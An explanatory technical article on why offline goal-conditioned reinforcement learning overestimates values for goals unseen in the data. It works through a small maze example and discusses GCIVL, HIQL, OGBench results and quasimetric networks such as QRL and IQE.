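# Value overestimation for unseen goals in offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

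## What does a goal-conditioned value function estimate, and when is a goal unseen?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. A goal-conditioned agent learns to reach many different goals, and its user names the goal only when using it. In the offline version, the agent must learn how to get from any place to any other using only a fixed set of recordings made earlier by a person, a script or another agent, with no practice of its own. This approach is most appealing in robotics, where trial and error with a real machine is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

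Most of these agents depend on a value function, a learned score of how soon the agent can reach a given goal from a given state. The recordings constrain this score tightly for some pairs of state and goal but barely for others. For the latter, the learned score can be far too high, an error called value overestimation for unseen goals. An agent that follows an inflated score heads for places it cannot reach, or takes a wrong turn on the way to places it can.

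### States, goals and values in a small maze

As an example, a robot in a maze moves one cell per step (up, down, left or right) and stays in place if it hits a wall.

```
             R
             Q
             P
 0   1   2   3   4
 #   #   X   #   5
10   9   8   7   6
```

The numbered cells form a U-shaped corridor. Cell 10 is only two rows below cell 0, but a wall separates them, so the walk from 0 to 10 takes ten steps. A side passage (P, Q, R) branches off cell 3. X has walls on all four sides.

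A state s describes the agent's whole situation. Here that is the cell; for a walking robot it also includes the angle of every joint. An action a is one move, and a policy π(a | s,g) gives the probability of each action in state s when the goal is g. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark used in much later work, takes full states as goals and sets the objective of reaching any state from any other in as few steps as possible.

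Two reward conventions are commonly used to express the objective of reaching a goal in as few steps as possible. Under the (0, 1) convention, the agent receives 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step. Under the (−1, 0) convention, it receives −1 per step until it arrives and 0 from then on. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The value V(s,g) is the expected sum of discounted rewards from state s when the goal is g. The action value Q(s,a,g) is the same expected sum when the agent first takes action a.

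For the robot in cell 0 with cell 10 as its goal, and γ = 0.99, the values under the best policy are:

- (0, 1) convention: V = γ¹⁰ ≈ 0.904
- (−1, 0) convention: V = −(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) = −(1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ) ≈ −9.56

Without discounting, the second figure is exactly −10, the negative of the number of steps. As long as the reward for arrival comes only once, either value can be converted into the other, so the choice is a matter of convenience. All values below use the (−1, 0) convention because it is easier to read, so a high value is one close to zero.

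If the robot can never reach its goal, the correct value is −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 for γ = 0.99. Any estimate closer to zero is an overestimate. Discounting also makes very distant goals hard to distinguish from unreachable ones. The longest route in OGBench takes a simulated humanoid about 3,000 steps. With γ = 0.995, its correct value differs by less than 0.0001 from −200, the value of an unreachable goal.

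Action values differ little even when the goal is near. From cell 0, a step to the right has an undiscounted Q of −10, and a step to the left, into the wall, has a Q of −11 because the robot loses only one step. The fewer steps it takes to recover from a bad move, the smaller this gap, and small errors in a learned value function are enough to make the worse action look better.

### Learning from recordings alone

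Suppose there are three recordings of the maze. Recording A runs from cell 0 to cell 6, recording B from cell 4 to cell 10, and recording C from P to Q. The learner may not collect any more data. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Choi, Lee and Seo, 2026) includes this ban on further interaction in its definition of the problem. The ban matters because an online agent that overrates a route will try it, fail and lower its estimate, while an offline agent never gets that correction.

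Most value-based methods learn by bootstrapping. They train V(s,g) towards r(s,g) + γV(s′,g), where s′ is the next state in the recording. With cell 10 as the goal and no discount, recording B first yields V(9,10) = −1, then V(8,10) = −1 + V(9,10) = −2, and so on back to V(4,10) = −6. Recording A contains a move from 3 to 4, so V(3,10) becomes −7, and eventually V(0,10) becomes −10, although no recording runs from 0 to 10. Combining parts of different recordings like this is called stitching. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026) point out in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that plain imitation of recorded actions cannot stitch.

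Bootstrapping can spread errors because it computes each estimate from another estimate. An error in V(4,10) would carry into V(3,10), and from there into the estimates for every cell back to 0.

The recordings do not come with useful goals, so the learner has to choose which goals to train on. Hindsight relabeling, known since 2017 as hindsight experience replay, takes a state that a trajectory reached and treats it as if it had been the goal. Recording A has seven states, which gives 21 pairs of a state and a later state. For each pair, the number of steps between them in the recording is enough to get from the first to the second. Relabeling solves the problem of sparse rewards because the trajectory reached every relabeled goal.

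But it never pairs cell 0 with cell 10. Ke, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Offline Goal-Conditioned Implicit V-Learning*, report that hindsight relabeling fails on tasks that require stitching, which is what one would expect: the chain of updates from V(4,10) back to V(0,10) can only happen if training asks about goal 10 in the states of recording A. The usual answer is to mix in random goals. According to *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025), it is common practice to do so because recordings cover only a limited share of all pairs. Ke and colleagues write the mixture as

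p(g | s) = α · (a random later state of the same trajectory) + (1 − α) · (a random state of the whole dataset).

With α = 1, the mixture reduces to hindsight relabeling. In OGBench, Park and colleagues train their value functions with goals that are future states 50% of the time, random states 30% of the time and the current state 20% of the time. They sample near future states more often than distant ones.

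Random goals nearly always come from a different trajectory. A typical OGBench maze dataset holds 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, so a random state has about one chance in a thousand of coming from the same trajectory. For close to 30% of the value function's training pairs, therefore, no single trajectory contains both the state and the goal. The OGBench paper reports that policies usually did better when trained only on future states as goals, except on the datasets built for stitching and exploration. It calls this unsatisfying because any stitching by the policy then depends on how a neural network happens to generalize.

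### Implicit Q-learning, GCIVL and HIQL

Recordings contain poor moves as well as good ones, so a plain average over them gives the value of the recorded behaviour, which may be far below the best that the data allow. The standard remedy is to bootstrap from the best next action, with the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′,g). Offline, the maximum includes actions that nobody tried in s′. Their Q values are guesses, and the maximum favours those that are too high. *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) lists the exploitation of such overestimated actions among the main difficulties of offline learning.

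Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine found a way around the maximum in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021). They replace it with an expectile, a kind of average that leans towards the high end. The expectile of a random quantity x at level τ is the number m that minimises the expected value of L(x − m), where

L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²

and 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 this is ordinary squared error, up to a constant factor, and m is the mean. At τ = 0.9 the loss weighs outcomes above m nine times as heavily as outcomes below it, so m moves up.

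Suppose that half of the recorded moves from a cell lead to a return of −10 and the other half, after a detour, to −12. The mean is −11, the expectile at τ = 0.9 is −10.2, and the expectile approaches −10 as τ approaches 1. If only one move in ten leads to −10, the expectile at τ = 0.9 is −11, so a rare good move raises the estimate only partway from −12 to −10.

Implicit Q-learning fits V(s) to an expectile of Q(s,a) over the actions recorded in s, and fits Q(s,a) to r + γV(s′) by squared error. Both fits use Q only at state-action pairs in the data, so the algorithm never queries an unrecorded action. It then learns a policy by imitating the recorded actions, each weighted by exp(β(Q − V)). *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) notes that β moves the policy between copying the recorded behaviour and choosing actions greedily.

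The goal-conditioned form that matters most here is GCIVL, goal-conditioned implicit V-learning. It drops Q altogether and minimises the average of

L( r(s,g) + γV̄(s′,g) − V(s,g) )

over recorded transitions from s to s′ and over goals from the mixture above. V̄ is a slowly updated copy of V that steadies the training. Since the loss contains no action at all, GCIVL can learn values from recordings without action labels, such as video, and needs labelled actions only to extract a policy. Recent methods, including those of Kang and colleagues and Choi and colleagues, still build on this loss.

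GCIVL is simple, but it overestimates values when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose an action leads half the time to a return of −10 and half the time to −100, so its true value is −55. GCIVL takes the expectile over next states, which at τ = 0.9 gives −19, as if the agent could choose the outcome. Implicit Q-learning avoids this bias because its Q averages over chance outcomes before the expectile compares actions. Park and colleagues explain in the HIQL paper that state recordings alone don't show whether a good outcome came from a good action or from luck, and that the loss is unbiased only if the environment is deterministic.

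HIQL (hierarchical implicit Q-learning) trains a single GCIVL value function and extracts two policies from it. A high-level policy proposes a subgoal k steps ahead, and a low-level policy picks an action to reach it. The high-level policy imitates the states reached k steps later in the recorded trajectories, giving more weight to states with higher value for the final goal. The low-level policy imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that lead to states with higher value for the subgoal.

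The policy is split because the gap between good and bad actions is small, as described above. The paper analyzes an agent that steps left or right on a line, with V(s,g) = −|s − g| plus random noise proportional to the distance. If the goal is 100 steps away and the noise has a standard deviation of a tenth of the distance, the paper's formula gives a single-level policy a 44% chance of stepping the wrong way. With subgoals ten steps ahead, the chance is at most 16%. The split helps against noise that scatters in both directions, but it does not correct the value function. If V is too high for some distant goal across a whole region of the maze, the policy can still choose the wrong subgoal.

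### When a goal counts as unseen

The safeguard in GCIVL covers only actions. For the recorded move from cell 6 to cell 7 and the random goal P, the target is −1 + γV(7,P). Both 7 and P occur in the data, but no recording leads from 7 to P, so V(7,P) is whatever the network happens to output. If that is −1 but the walk from 7 to P actually takes five steps, the agent has overestimated the value for a goal without considering any unrecorded action. Overestimating an action is a different mistake, such as assigning a high Q to pushing against the wall in cell 0, an action that appears in no recording. An algorithm can rule out overestimated actions entirely and still overestimate values for unseen goals.

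"Unseen" can mean several things, and Ke and colleagues define some of them. A pair (s,g) is in-trajectory if g comes later than s in the same recording, and cross-trajectory otherwise. It is connected if a chain of recorded transitions leads from s to g, even if they come from different recordings, and unconnected otherwise. The maze has an example of each case.

| Kind of pair | Example | In the recordings | In the maze |
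|---|---|---|---|
| In-trajectory | 0 to 6 | Recording A makes the whole trip | 6 steps |
| Cross-trajectory, connected | 0 to 10 | A as far as cell 4, then B | 10 steps |
| Unconnected, recorded goal | 0 to Q | No chain; C starts at P | 5 steps |
| Unrecorded but reachable goal | 0 to R | R appears nowhere | 6 steps |
| Unreachable goal | 0 to X | X appears nowhere | No route |

These definitions depend on direction. The pair 6 to 0 counts as cross-trajectory even though both cells occur in recording A, because they appear there in the opposite order. It is also unconnected, because no recording contains a move back along the corridor, although the robot can turn round and walk back.

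A chain of recorded transitions proves that a trip is possible (with some luck, if the environment is random), but a trip may also be possible when the data contain no such chain. The three recordings visit 13 different cells, which form 156 ordered pairs of distinct cells. Of these, 40 are in-trajectory, 16 are cross-trajectory but connected, and 100 are unconnected, although the robot could make every one of those trips.

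The recordings contain no direct evidence about the trip from 0 to R or the trip from 0 to X. A method that lowers the value of all unconnected pairs, as the conservative penalty of Ke and colleagues aims to do, gets X right but may undervalue Q and R, which can be reached. A method that raises these values makes the opposite error by overestimating X. How much error a remedy introduces therefore depends on how many of the unconnected pairs are real routes, which we cannot determine from the dataset.

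Whether a state and a goal are connected is less clear-cut in continuous environments than in a grid. Two recordings of a four-legged robot may cross the same spot on the floor, but they will almost never match in all 29 numbers that describe the robot's state. Taken literally, the definition therefore leaves a state and a goal from different trajectories unconnected in nearly every case. Stitching then works only because the network gives similar values to similar states, which can also lead it to assign a high value to a state from which the goal is far away.

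### What OGBench tests

OGBench has eight types of environment and 85 datasets. In its mazes, the agent steers a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid. In another task, the ant dribbles a ball. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm stacks cubes, works in a scene with a drawer and a window, or solves a button puzzle. There is also a drawing task. OGBench includes six reference algorithms, among them GCIVL, HIQL and a method whose network satisfies the triangle inequality by construction.

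The maze datasets differ in how much they leave to the learner:

- *navigate*: a competent but noisy controller walks to one random goal after another, so single recordings cover long routes.
- *stitch*: each recording spans at most four maze cells, and the agent must join up to eight of them to complete a test task. Recordings A and B are a miniature of this.
- *explore*: the controller changes direction at random every ten steps, under heavy noise. The data cover much of the maze but hardly ever show purposeful travel.

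For the manipulation tasks, scripts move random objects or press random buttons. The largest puzzle has 24 buttons, so it has 16,777,216 configurations. Its dataset has only five million transitions, so most configurations are goals that the dataset doesn't contain. Broad coverage mattered more than skilful recordings. When Park and colleagues removed the noise from the expert's actions on the simplest cube task, success fell from 99% to 6%.

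The *teleport* mazes add black holes, which send the agent to one of three white holes at random, one of which is a dead end. A value function that treats lucky exits as the result of good decisions, as GCIVL's tends to, will overestimate the value of entering a black hole.

Each OGBench task has five fixed pairs of start and goal, with small random variations, and the score is the average success rate over the five. Every test goal is meant to be reachable. This needs checking in the puzzle, where pressing a button flips its own colour and that of its neighbours. On the 4×4 board, the matrix of button effects has rank 12 instead of 16, so only one colour pattern in sixteen can be reached from a given start. The OGBench paper reports a check that every test goal has a solution. An agent therefore gains nothing on OGBench by recognising impossible goals, but it loses points whenever it wrongly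 treats a reachable goal as impossible.

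## How does a value that no data corrects become too high and spread?

Ke and colleagues explain the error with a four-state example. The recordings contain a move a from s1 to s2, a move from s2 to the goal g1, and a move a′ from s1 to s3. No recorded path leads from s3 to g1. Each move gives a reward of −1, and there is no discount.

```
s1 --a---> s2 -----> g1
  \
   --a'--> s3        (no recorded path to g1)
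```

Training then assigns the values as follows:

1. V(g1,g1) = 0, because the agent has arrived.
2. V(s2,g1) = −1 + 0 = −1, which is correct.
3. V(s3,g1) starts at some arbitrary number, here 0, and stays there because no recorded path connects it to the goal. Only the goal itself should have a value of 0, so the agent rates s3 as highly as g1.
4. From s1, move a is worth −1 + (−1) = −2 and move a′ is worth −1 + 0 = −1. The update keeps the higher number, so V(s1,g1) becomes −1 where −2 is right. The policy compares the same two numbers and turns towards s3.

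The value of (s1, g1) is wrong because of the value of another pair, (s3, g1), even though the recordings contain the whole route from s1 to g1. If V(s3, g1) had started at −50, move a′ would have been worth −51, and the maximum would have come from another move. Arbitrary starting values can be too high or too low, but only those that are too high spread to earlier states.

The training loss does not show the error. V(s1,g1) and V(s2,g1) equal their targets exactly, and s3 has no target for this goal, so the loss is zero. It could also be zero with any other number at s3.

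The error grows with the length of the correct route. If the route through s2 took 60 steps, V(s1,g1) would still be −1, which is 59 too high. The same overestimation can occur in the maze with the side passage. Recording C ends at Q, so V(Q,10) keeps its initial value of 0 and V(P,10) becomes −1. Suppose a fourth recording includes a step from cell 3 into P. Then V(3,10) rises from −7 to −2 and V(0,10) from −10 to −5, and the robot enters the dead-end passage when trying to reach cell 10.

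GCIVL replaces the maximum with an expectile, which reduces the effect. Ke and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, each GCIVL update evaluates a policy that favours the recorded moves with higher current estimates. At τ = 0.9, OGBench's setting for GCIVL, V(s1,g1) is −1.1 if a and a′ are equally common in the data, and −1.5 if only one recorded move in ten goes to s3.

*Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) attributes the overestimation of unconnected pairs to the expectile's optimism. That is only part of the cause, since a plain average over two equally common moves would also give −1.5 instead of −2. The expectile mainly makes the error one-sided. If the value at s3 started at −50, the plain average would fall to −26.5, but the expectile only to −6.9.

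### A bound on how errors spread

Ke and colleagues also derive a general bound. Let V* be the correct value under the best policy and Vₖ the estimate after k rounds of training. Let T be the update that replaces V(s,g) by r(s,g) + γ max V(s′,g), where the maximum runs over the states s′ that an action can lead to. The bound is

ζₖ(s,g) ≤ δₖ(s,g) + γ · max ζₖ₋₁(s′,g)

with these terms:

- ζₖ(s,g) = |Vₖ(s,g) − V*(s,g)| is the total error of the estimate.
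- δₖ(s,g) = |Vₖ(s,g) − TVₖ₋₁(s,g)| is the fitting error, the distance between the new estimate and the target for that round.
- max ζₖ₋₁(s′,g) is the largest total error among the possible next states, one round earlier.

The proof starts with the triangle inequality, which bounds the total error by the fitting error plus the distance from the target to V*. Because T leaves V* unchanged, the reward cancels in that distance, leaving γ times the difference between two maxima. That difference is never larger than the largest difference between matching entries.

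More training or a larger network can reduce δ, but neither supplies the missing information about s3. Discounting shrinks a distant error slowly, because applying the bound n times multiplies the error by γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this factor is about 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.13 after 200, so an error of 90 at one state permits an error of up to about 54 at a state 50 steps earlier.

The bound can be far above the actual error. In the four-state example with γ = 0.99, if g1 is unreachable from s3, the error at s3 is 100. The bound then allows an error of 99 at s1, where the actual error is 0.99. Because the bound uses absolute values, it shows that errors can spread but not whether they are overestimates or underestimates. The upward direction comes from the maximum.

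### Which values does training really leave alone?

Ke and colleagues write that V(s3,g1) cannot be updated because no path connects s3 to g1. This is true if s3 is the last state of a recording and occurs nowhere else, because training updates a value only at states where a recorded move begins.

If recorded moves do leave s3, training updates V(s3,g1) even though none of them leads to g1. Suppose these moves go round a loop. Each state in the loop has a target of −1 plus γ times the value of the next state, so every full sweep of updates lowers all of them. Starting from 0, with γ = 0.99, the values are:

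| Full sweeps over the loop | V(s3,g1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −9.6 |
| 100 | −63.4 |
| 500 | −99.3 |
| Limit | −100 |

The loop's value slowly falls toward −1/(1 − γ), the correct value for an unreachable goal. After k sweeps it is −(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), which is also the correct value of a state k steps from the goal. So after 100 sweeps, the loop still has a higher value than any real route of more than 100 steps.

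The effect of this slowness depends on how long training lasts. In OGBench, the slowly updated copy that supplies GCIVL's targets moves 0.5% of the way towards the current value function at each training step. Even if the network fitted every target immediately, the value would take about 20,000 training steps to reach −63 and about 92,000 to reach −99. Park and colleagues train for a million steps, so there is time for the error to disappear.

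That calculation assumes that training keeps returning to the same pairs, but it can't do this for most of them. A million steps with 1,024 pairs each give about a billion training pairs, of which about 300 million have random goals. A dataset of a million states has 10¹² possible state-goal pairs, so training with random goals covers at most about 0.03% of them. The value of a pair that training never visits depends on how the network generalizes from similar pairs.

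A dead end can also keep the values of a whole region from falling. If one state in the loop has a recorded exit to a dead end with a value of 0, the maximum holds that state at −1 and the state before it at about −2, however long training continues. Every recording has a last state, so the stitch dataset for the large PointMaze, in which the agent steers a point, has 5,000 of them, one for each 200-step recording. The navigate dataset for the same maze has 1,000. If no state occurred twice and every last state kept a value of 0, no state in the stitch data would fall below about −87 for any goal, because a last state is never more than 200 steps away.

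In practice, other recordings usually pass close to the last state of a recording, and the network gives that state a value similar to those of the states nearby. This is especially likely in PointMaze, where a state is just two coordinates. Dead ends should cause the largest errors at the edges of the data, where no other recording passes nearby.

A related field provides evidence that such edges can ruin learning. Some offline agents learn a simulator from the recordings and then practise in it for short runs of k steps, each starting from a recorded state. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies the states that such an agent can reach only on the last step of a run. Training uses the values of these states as targets but never updates those values, which the paper calls "bootstrapping from the void".

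When Sims and colleagues replaced the learned simulator with the true dynamics, existing methods failed completely on most tasks. Researchers had previously blamed these agents' failures on simulator errors. On one walking task, the Q values grew exponentially during training. Simulator errors could explain this only if the simulated rewards were around 10⁸, but they stayed below 10. In a small test environment, correcting only the values of the edge states solved the problem, so a small set of uncorrected states had been enough to spoil the values of all the others. Unlike GCIVL, these agents also maximise over unrecorded actions, so the exponential growth may not occur in GCIVL.

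### Why a starting value of zero is optimistic

The choice between the (−1, 0) and (0, 1) reward conventions matters for values that training never corrects, although it is only a matter of convenience for correct values. An untrained network typically outputs values near 0. Under the (−1, 0) convention, which GCIVL uses in OGBench, correct values lie between −1/(1 − γ) and 0, so 0 is the best possible value. Under the (0, 1) convention, they lie between 0 and 1, and 0 is the value of a goal that the agent will never reach.

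The four-state example with γ = 0.99 comes out differently under the two conventions:

| | (−1, 0) reward | (0, 1) reward |
|---|---|---|
| V(s2,g1), correct | −1 | 0.99 |
| V(s3,g1), initial value | 0 | 0 |
| From s1 through s2 | −1.99 | 0.98 |
| From s1 through s3 | −1 | 0 |
| Move chosen in s1 | a′ (wrong) | a (right) |

Both columns use the same data and update rule. A value v under the (0, 1) convention corresponds to (v − 1)/(1 − γ) under the other, so starting from 0 in the right-hand column is equivalent to starting from −100 in the left-hand column. An engineer could therefore keep the −1 reward and get the same protection by setting the network's initial output to −100.

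A pessimistic start would solve the problem in a table, where an entry keeps its initial value until an update changes it. In a network, training on one pair also changes the outputs for others, so the values of uncorrected pairs drift from where they started. Under the (0, 1) convention, even a small upward drift can make an unreachable goal look distant but reachable, because with γ = 0.99 an output of 0.05 is the correct value of a goal about 300 steps away. A pessimistic start also undervalues every goal that the agent could reach by a route missing from the recordings.

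OGBench's results don't show how much the reward convention matters. Its contrastive method corresponds to the (0, 1) reward and scores 0% on the stitch dataset of the large PointMaze. But it learns by distinguishing a trajectory's future states from random ones, without bootstrapping, so it differs from GCIVL in much more than its reward.

### Adding random goals to GCIVL

Ke and colleagues tested the effect of random goals by training GCIVL on the large PointMaze for a million steps per run. They set α, the share of goals that come from later in the same trajectory, to 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 or 1.0. On the navigate dataset, where single recordings join the test starts to their goals, GCIVL did best at α = 1.0, which uses no random goals. On the stitch dataset, where no single recording does so, it failed at every setting. Ke and colleagues report that lowering α reduced performance on both datasets.

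GCIVL therefore has no good setting for stitching, because random goals supply the pairs it needs for the test but also add unconnected pairs.

In OGBench, GCIVL with 30% random goals averages a 12% success rate on the stitch dataset of the large PointMaze, with 60% on one test goal and roughly 0% on the other four. In the medium maze, with recordings of the same length and the same mixture of goals, it averages 70%. GCIVL can evidently stitch over shorter distances, but it usually fails in the larger maze.

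Overestimation would explain this, because a longer route passes more places where a false shortcut can look better. But the experiment measures success and not the error in the values, and there is a rival explanation. Zhang (2026), in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, compares two ways of continuing from the same state and action. Both receive −1 at every step until a final time T, and they differ only in their probability of being at the goal at T, which is p for one and q for the other. Their action values at time t then differ by

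γ^(T − t) · (p − q).

With γ = 0.99, the values of certain success and certain failure differ by 0.37 when the goal is 100 steps away and by 0.007 when it is 500 steps away. Counting the penalties that the failing agent would keep receiving after T makes both gaps a hundred times larger, but they still shrink at the same rate with distance. For distant goals, small errors in either direction are therefore enough to hide the difference, even without systematic overestimation.

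Zhang also bounds the probability that the difference exceeds the estimation error. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like distribution) with a scale of at least 2, that probability is at most γ^(T − t)/e, or about 13% at 100 steps. Zhang presents this as a stylized result, not a general theorem about failure. For instance, it doesn't apply if one way of continuing reaches the goal much earlier than T.

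A plot of learned values by Ke and colleagues fits the rival explanation at least as well as their own. In the stitch dataset of the giant PointMaze, GCIVL's values for states far from the goal stay around −200. OGBench uses γ = 0.995 for that maze, so −200 is the value of an unreachable goal. The longest PointMaze task takes about 600 steps, for which the correct value is about −190, so the learned values are, if anything, too low. They also hardly vary, which gives the policy almost no signal to follow.

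The best support for overestimation is indirect. Ke and colleagues propose a method that penalizes the values of random pairs, and it did badly on both kinds of data when they removed the penalty. The two explanations are also compatible, because where correct values hardly differ, even a slight overestimate can reverse the order of two moves.

### Unrecorded actions are a separate source of error

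Taking the maximum over unrecorded actions is a second source of overestimation, even with a single task and no goals. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe how an overestimated value for the next action raises the value of the current one, and how the error then accumulates as it spreads to earlier states.

The maximum can be too high even when the guesses are right on average. Suppose the robot is in cell 1 of the maze and its goal is cell 10. The recorded move to the right has a value of −9. Moves up and down run into walls, so their correct value is −10, but nobody recorded them. Suppose each guess is independently 3 too high or 3 too low with equal probability. Leaving aside the move back to cell 0, the maximum is −7 in three cases out of four and −9 in the fourth, an average of −7.5. That is 1.5 above the correct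 maximum of −9, and the error carries over to V(0,10). With a network, such errors can compound, and Sims and colleagues note that Q values in such agents often grow without limit.

Implicit Q-learning removes this source, and Choi and colleagues point out that its goal-conditioned version does too. But the error in the four-state example remains, because the recordings contain both a and a′. The target for Q(s1,a′,g1) is −1 + γV(s3,g1), which involves no unrecorded action but includes the guessed value of s3.

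GCIVL separates the two sources because it has no Q. When it overvalues an unconnected pair, the cause cannot be an inflated Q for an unrecorded action. Implicit Q-learning in OGBench separates them less well, because for most tasks it trains the policy to choose actions with a high Q, and these can include unrecorded actions. In random environments, lucky outcomes can still inflate GCIVL's values and lead the agent onto unreliable routes. Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) call this effect a path mirage in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*.

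## Why do values leak to goals that only look close?

The value network can also cause overestimation by itself, even when recordings connect the state to the goal. A network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, and if the inputs are coordinates, two places on opposite sides of a wall have nearly identical inputs. High values near the goal then leak through the wall to places that are a long walk away. Kang and colleagues call this error overgeneralization.

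### Straight-line distance and walking distance

In the maze, cell 0 is two rows above cell 10. Suppose a network has learned that values are high around cell 10 and extends them to the top corridor by straight-line distance. Without discounting, it gets these values for goal 10:

| State | Correct value | Value from straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −9 | −2.2 |
| 2 | −8 | −2.8 |
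| 3 | −7 | −3.6 |
| 4 | −6 | −4.5 |

Every estimate is too high, and the order is reversed. The correct values rise towards cell 4, where the corridor turns down, while the estimates rise towards cell 0, where the robot faces a wall.

In principle, bootstrapping should correct this error. Recording A contains the move from 0 to 1, so the target for V(0,10) is −1 − 2.2 = −3.2, which is below the estimate of −2. But a smooth function fits the correct values badly, because they change by 10 across the wall between cells 0 and 10 and by only 1 between neighbouring cells of the corridor. Training also covers too few pairs to correct most of these errors directly. The problem may be worse for the four-legged ant, because only two of the 29 numbers in its state give its position.

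*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that made nearby positions easier to tell apart by adding 256 features to the agent's observation. These were the sines and cosines of its position at 128 random frequencies. At high frequencies, even neighbouring positions produce very different features. With these features, GCIVL's success rate in the large AntMaze rose from 32% to 84%. This fits the leakage explanation, but the experiment measured success, not values, and the features may have helped the policy directly.

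A more exact description of the goal made little difference. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by its travel times from all other states, which the method estimates from the data. When Sakib and colleagues replaced these estimates with exact travel times computed from the maze map, GCIVL averaged 48% over five tasks, compared with 51% using the learned estimates.

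The most direct evidence of leakage comes from Kang and colleagues' maps of learned values for the stitch dataset of the large AntMaze. GCIVL with a plain network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) gives high values to places just across a wall from the goal. Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL) doesn't, and its values fall steadily along the corridors. QRL differs from GCIVL in both its network and its training objective, so the maps alone don't show which one prevents the leak.

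### Networks that obey the triangle inequality

QRL's network can only represent quasimetrics. A quasimetric is a function d that is never negative, is zero from any point to itself, and satisfies the triangle inequality

d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g)

for all s, w and g. Unlike an ordinary distance, it may differ in the two directions, as travel times do on a hill.

Optimal travel times obey the triangle inequality. Taking the fastest route from s to w and then the fastest route from w to g is one way to get from s to g, so the fastest route from s to g can't take longer.

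With d(s,g) = −V(s,g), the triangle inequality says that V(s,g) is at least V(s,w) + V(w,g). It still holds with discounting, because the discounted length of a trip of a + b steps is that of the first a steps plus γᵃ times that of the other b. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023), which introduced QRL, also proves the converse, that every quasimetric is the negative of the optimal value function of some environment. Restricting a network to quasimetrics therefore excludes many wrong value functions and no correct ones. However, the values of a suboptimal policy may violate the inequality, and so may the intermediate estimates during training.

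One way to build the inequality into a network is IQE, from Wang and Isola (2022), in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*. An encoder turns each state into a table of numbers with k rows. For a start with table u and a goal with table v, each row i gives the distance

dᵢ(u,v) = total length covered by the intervals [uᵢⱼ, max(uᵢⱼ, vᵢⱼ)] over all columns j.

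Overlapping stretches count once. If a row is (0, 1) for the start and (2, 4) for the goal, the intervals are [0, 2] and [1, 4], which together cover a length of 4. From goal to start, both intervals shrink to single points, so the distance is 0.

The triangle inequality holds for any tables, so it holds however training changes the encoder. Given a third table w, any point x in the interval from uᵢⱼ to vᵢⱼ also lies in the interval from uᵢⱼ to wᵢⱼ if wᵢⱼ is at least x, and in the interval from wᵢⱼ to vᵢⱼ otherwise. The intervals for the two legs of the detour through w therefore cover everything that the direct intervals cover, so their total length is at least as large. IQE then adds up the rows, or mixes their maximum with their mean, and both operations preserve the inequality.

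QRL trains this network without bootstrapping. It maximises the average d(s,g) over random states and goals, subject to d(s,s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded move from s to s′. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, which stop when the shortest chain is tight. Each recorded route from s to g limits d(s,g) to the route's length, and the maximisation pushes d(s,g) up to that limit. Wang and colleagues prove that the result equals the optimal travel time if the environment is deterministic and the samples cover it sufficiently.

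### Is it the network or the objective?

To separate the two, Kang and colleagues trained all four combinations on the same AntMaze data and mapped their values:

| Objective | Plain network | IQE |
|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | High values leak through walls | Much less leakage |
| QRL | Unstable training, no usable values | Values follow the corridors |

They conclude that the network accounts for QRL's clean map. The GCIVL row supports this well, since only the network changes. The QRL row is weaker evidence, because QRL's objective makes little sense without a triangle inequality. A plain network can give every recorded move a distance of 1 and every other pair an arbitrarily large distance, and the objective does not penalise this.

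In an older experiment that leads to the same conclusion, Wang and colleagues collected data by driving a simulated car at random in a valley. They then scored several methods on reaching nine states, with 100 as the score of a planner that knows the true dynamics. Q-learning with hindsight relabeling scored 22 with an unrestricted value function and 86 with a quasimetric one, which matched QRL. A planner restricted to the recorded transitions scored only 76. Some generalization beyond the recorded data therefore helps, and a remedy that removed all of it would hurt performance.

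Kang and colleagues also found the leak in two other methods with plain networks, and in a contrastive method that scores a pair by the dot product of two embeddings. When the contrastive method used the distance between the embeddings instead, the leak largely disappeared. Ripples remained across the map, but these false peaks are a different problem from leakage.

A quasimetric network doesn't always produce a clean map of distances, though. In *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) mapped learned distances on the explore dataset of the large AntMaze. They describe the distances from goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning as resembling straight-line distance, as one would expect from a plain network. But they report the same for CMD, a contrastive method with a quasimetric network, and QRL's map contained many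 artifacts. The data and the training objective evidently matter too.

### What the inequality guarantees for an unseen pair

Recording A covers the trip from 0 to 4, and recording B covers the trip from 4 to 10. If a quasimetric network has learned distances of 4 and 6 for these trips, then d(0,10) can't exceed 10, and the value can't be lower than −10. Every pair of states gets a value at least as high as that of its best chain of known segments, so the network stitches recordings together without a separate chain of updates for each new goal.

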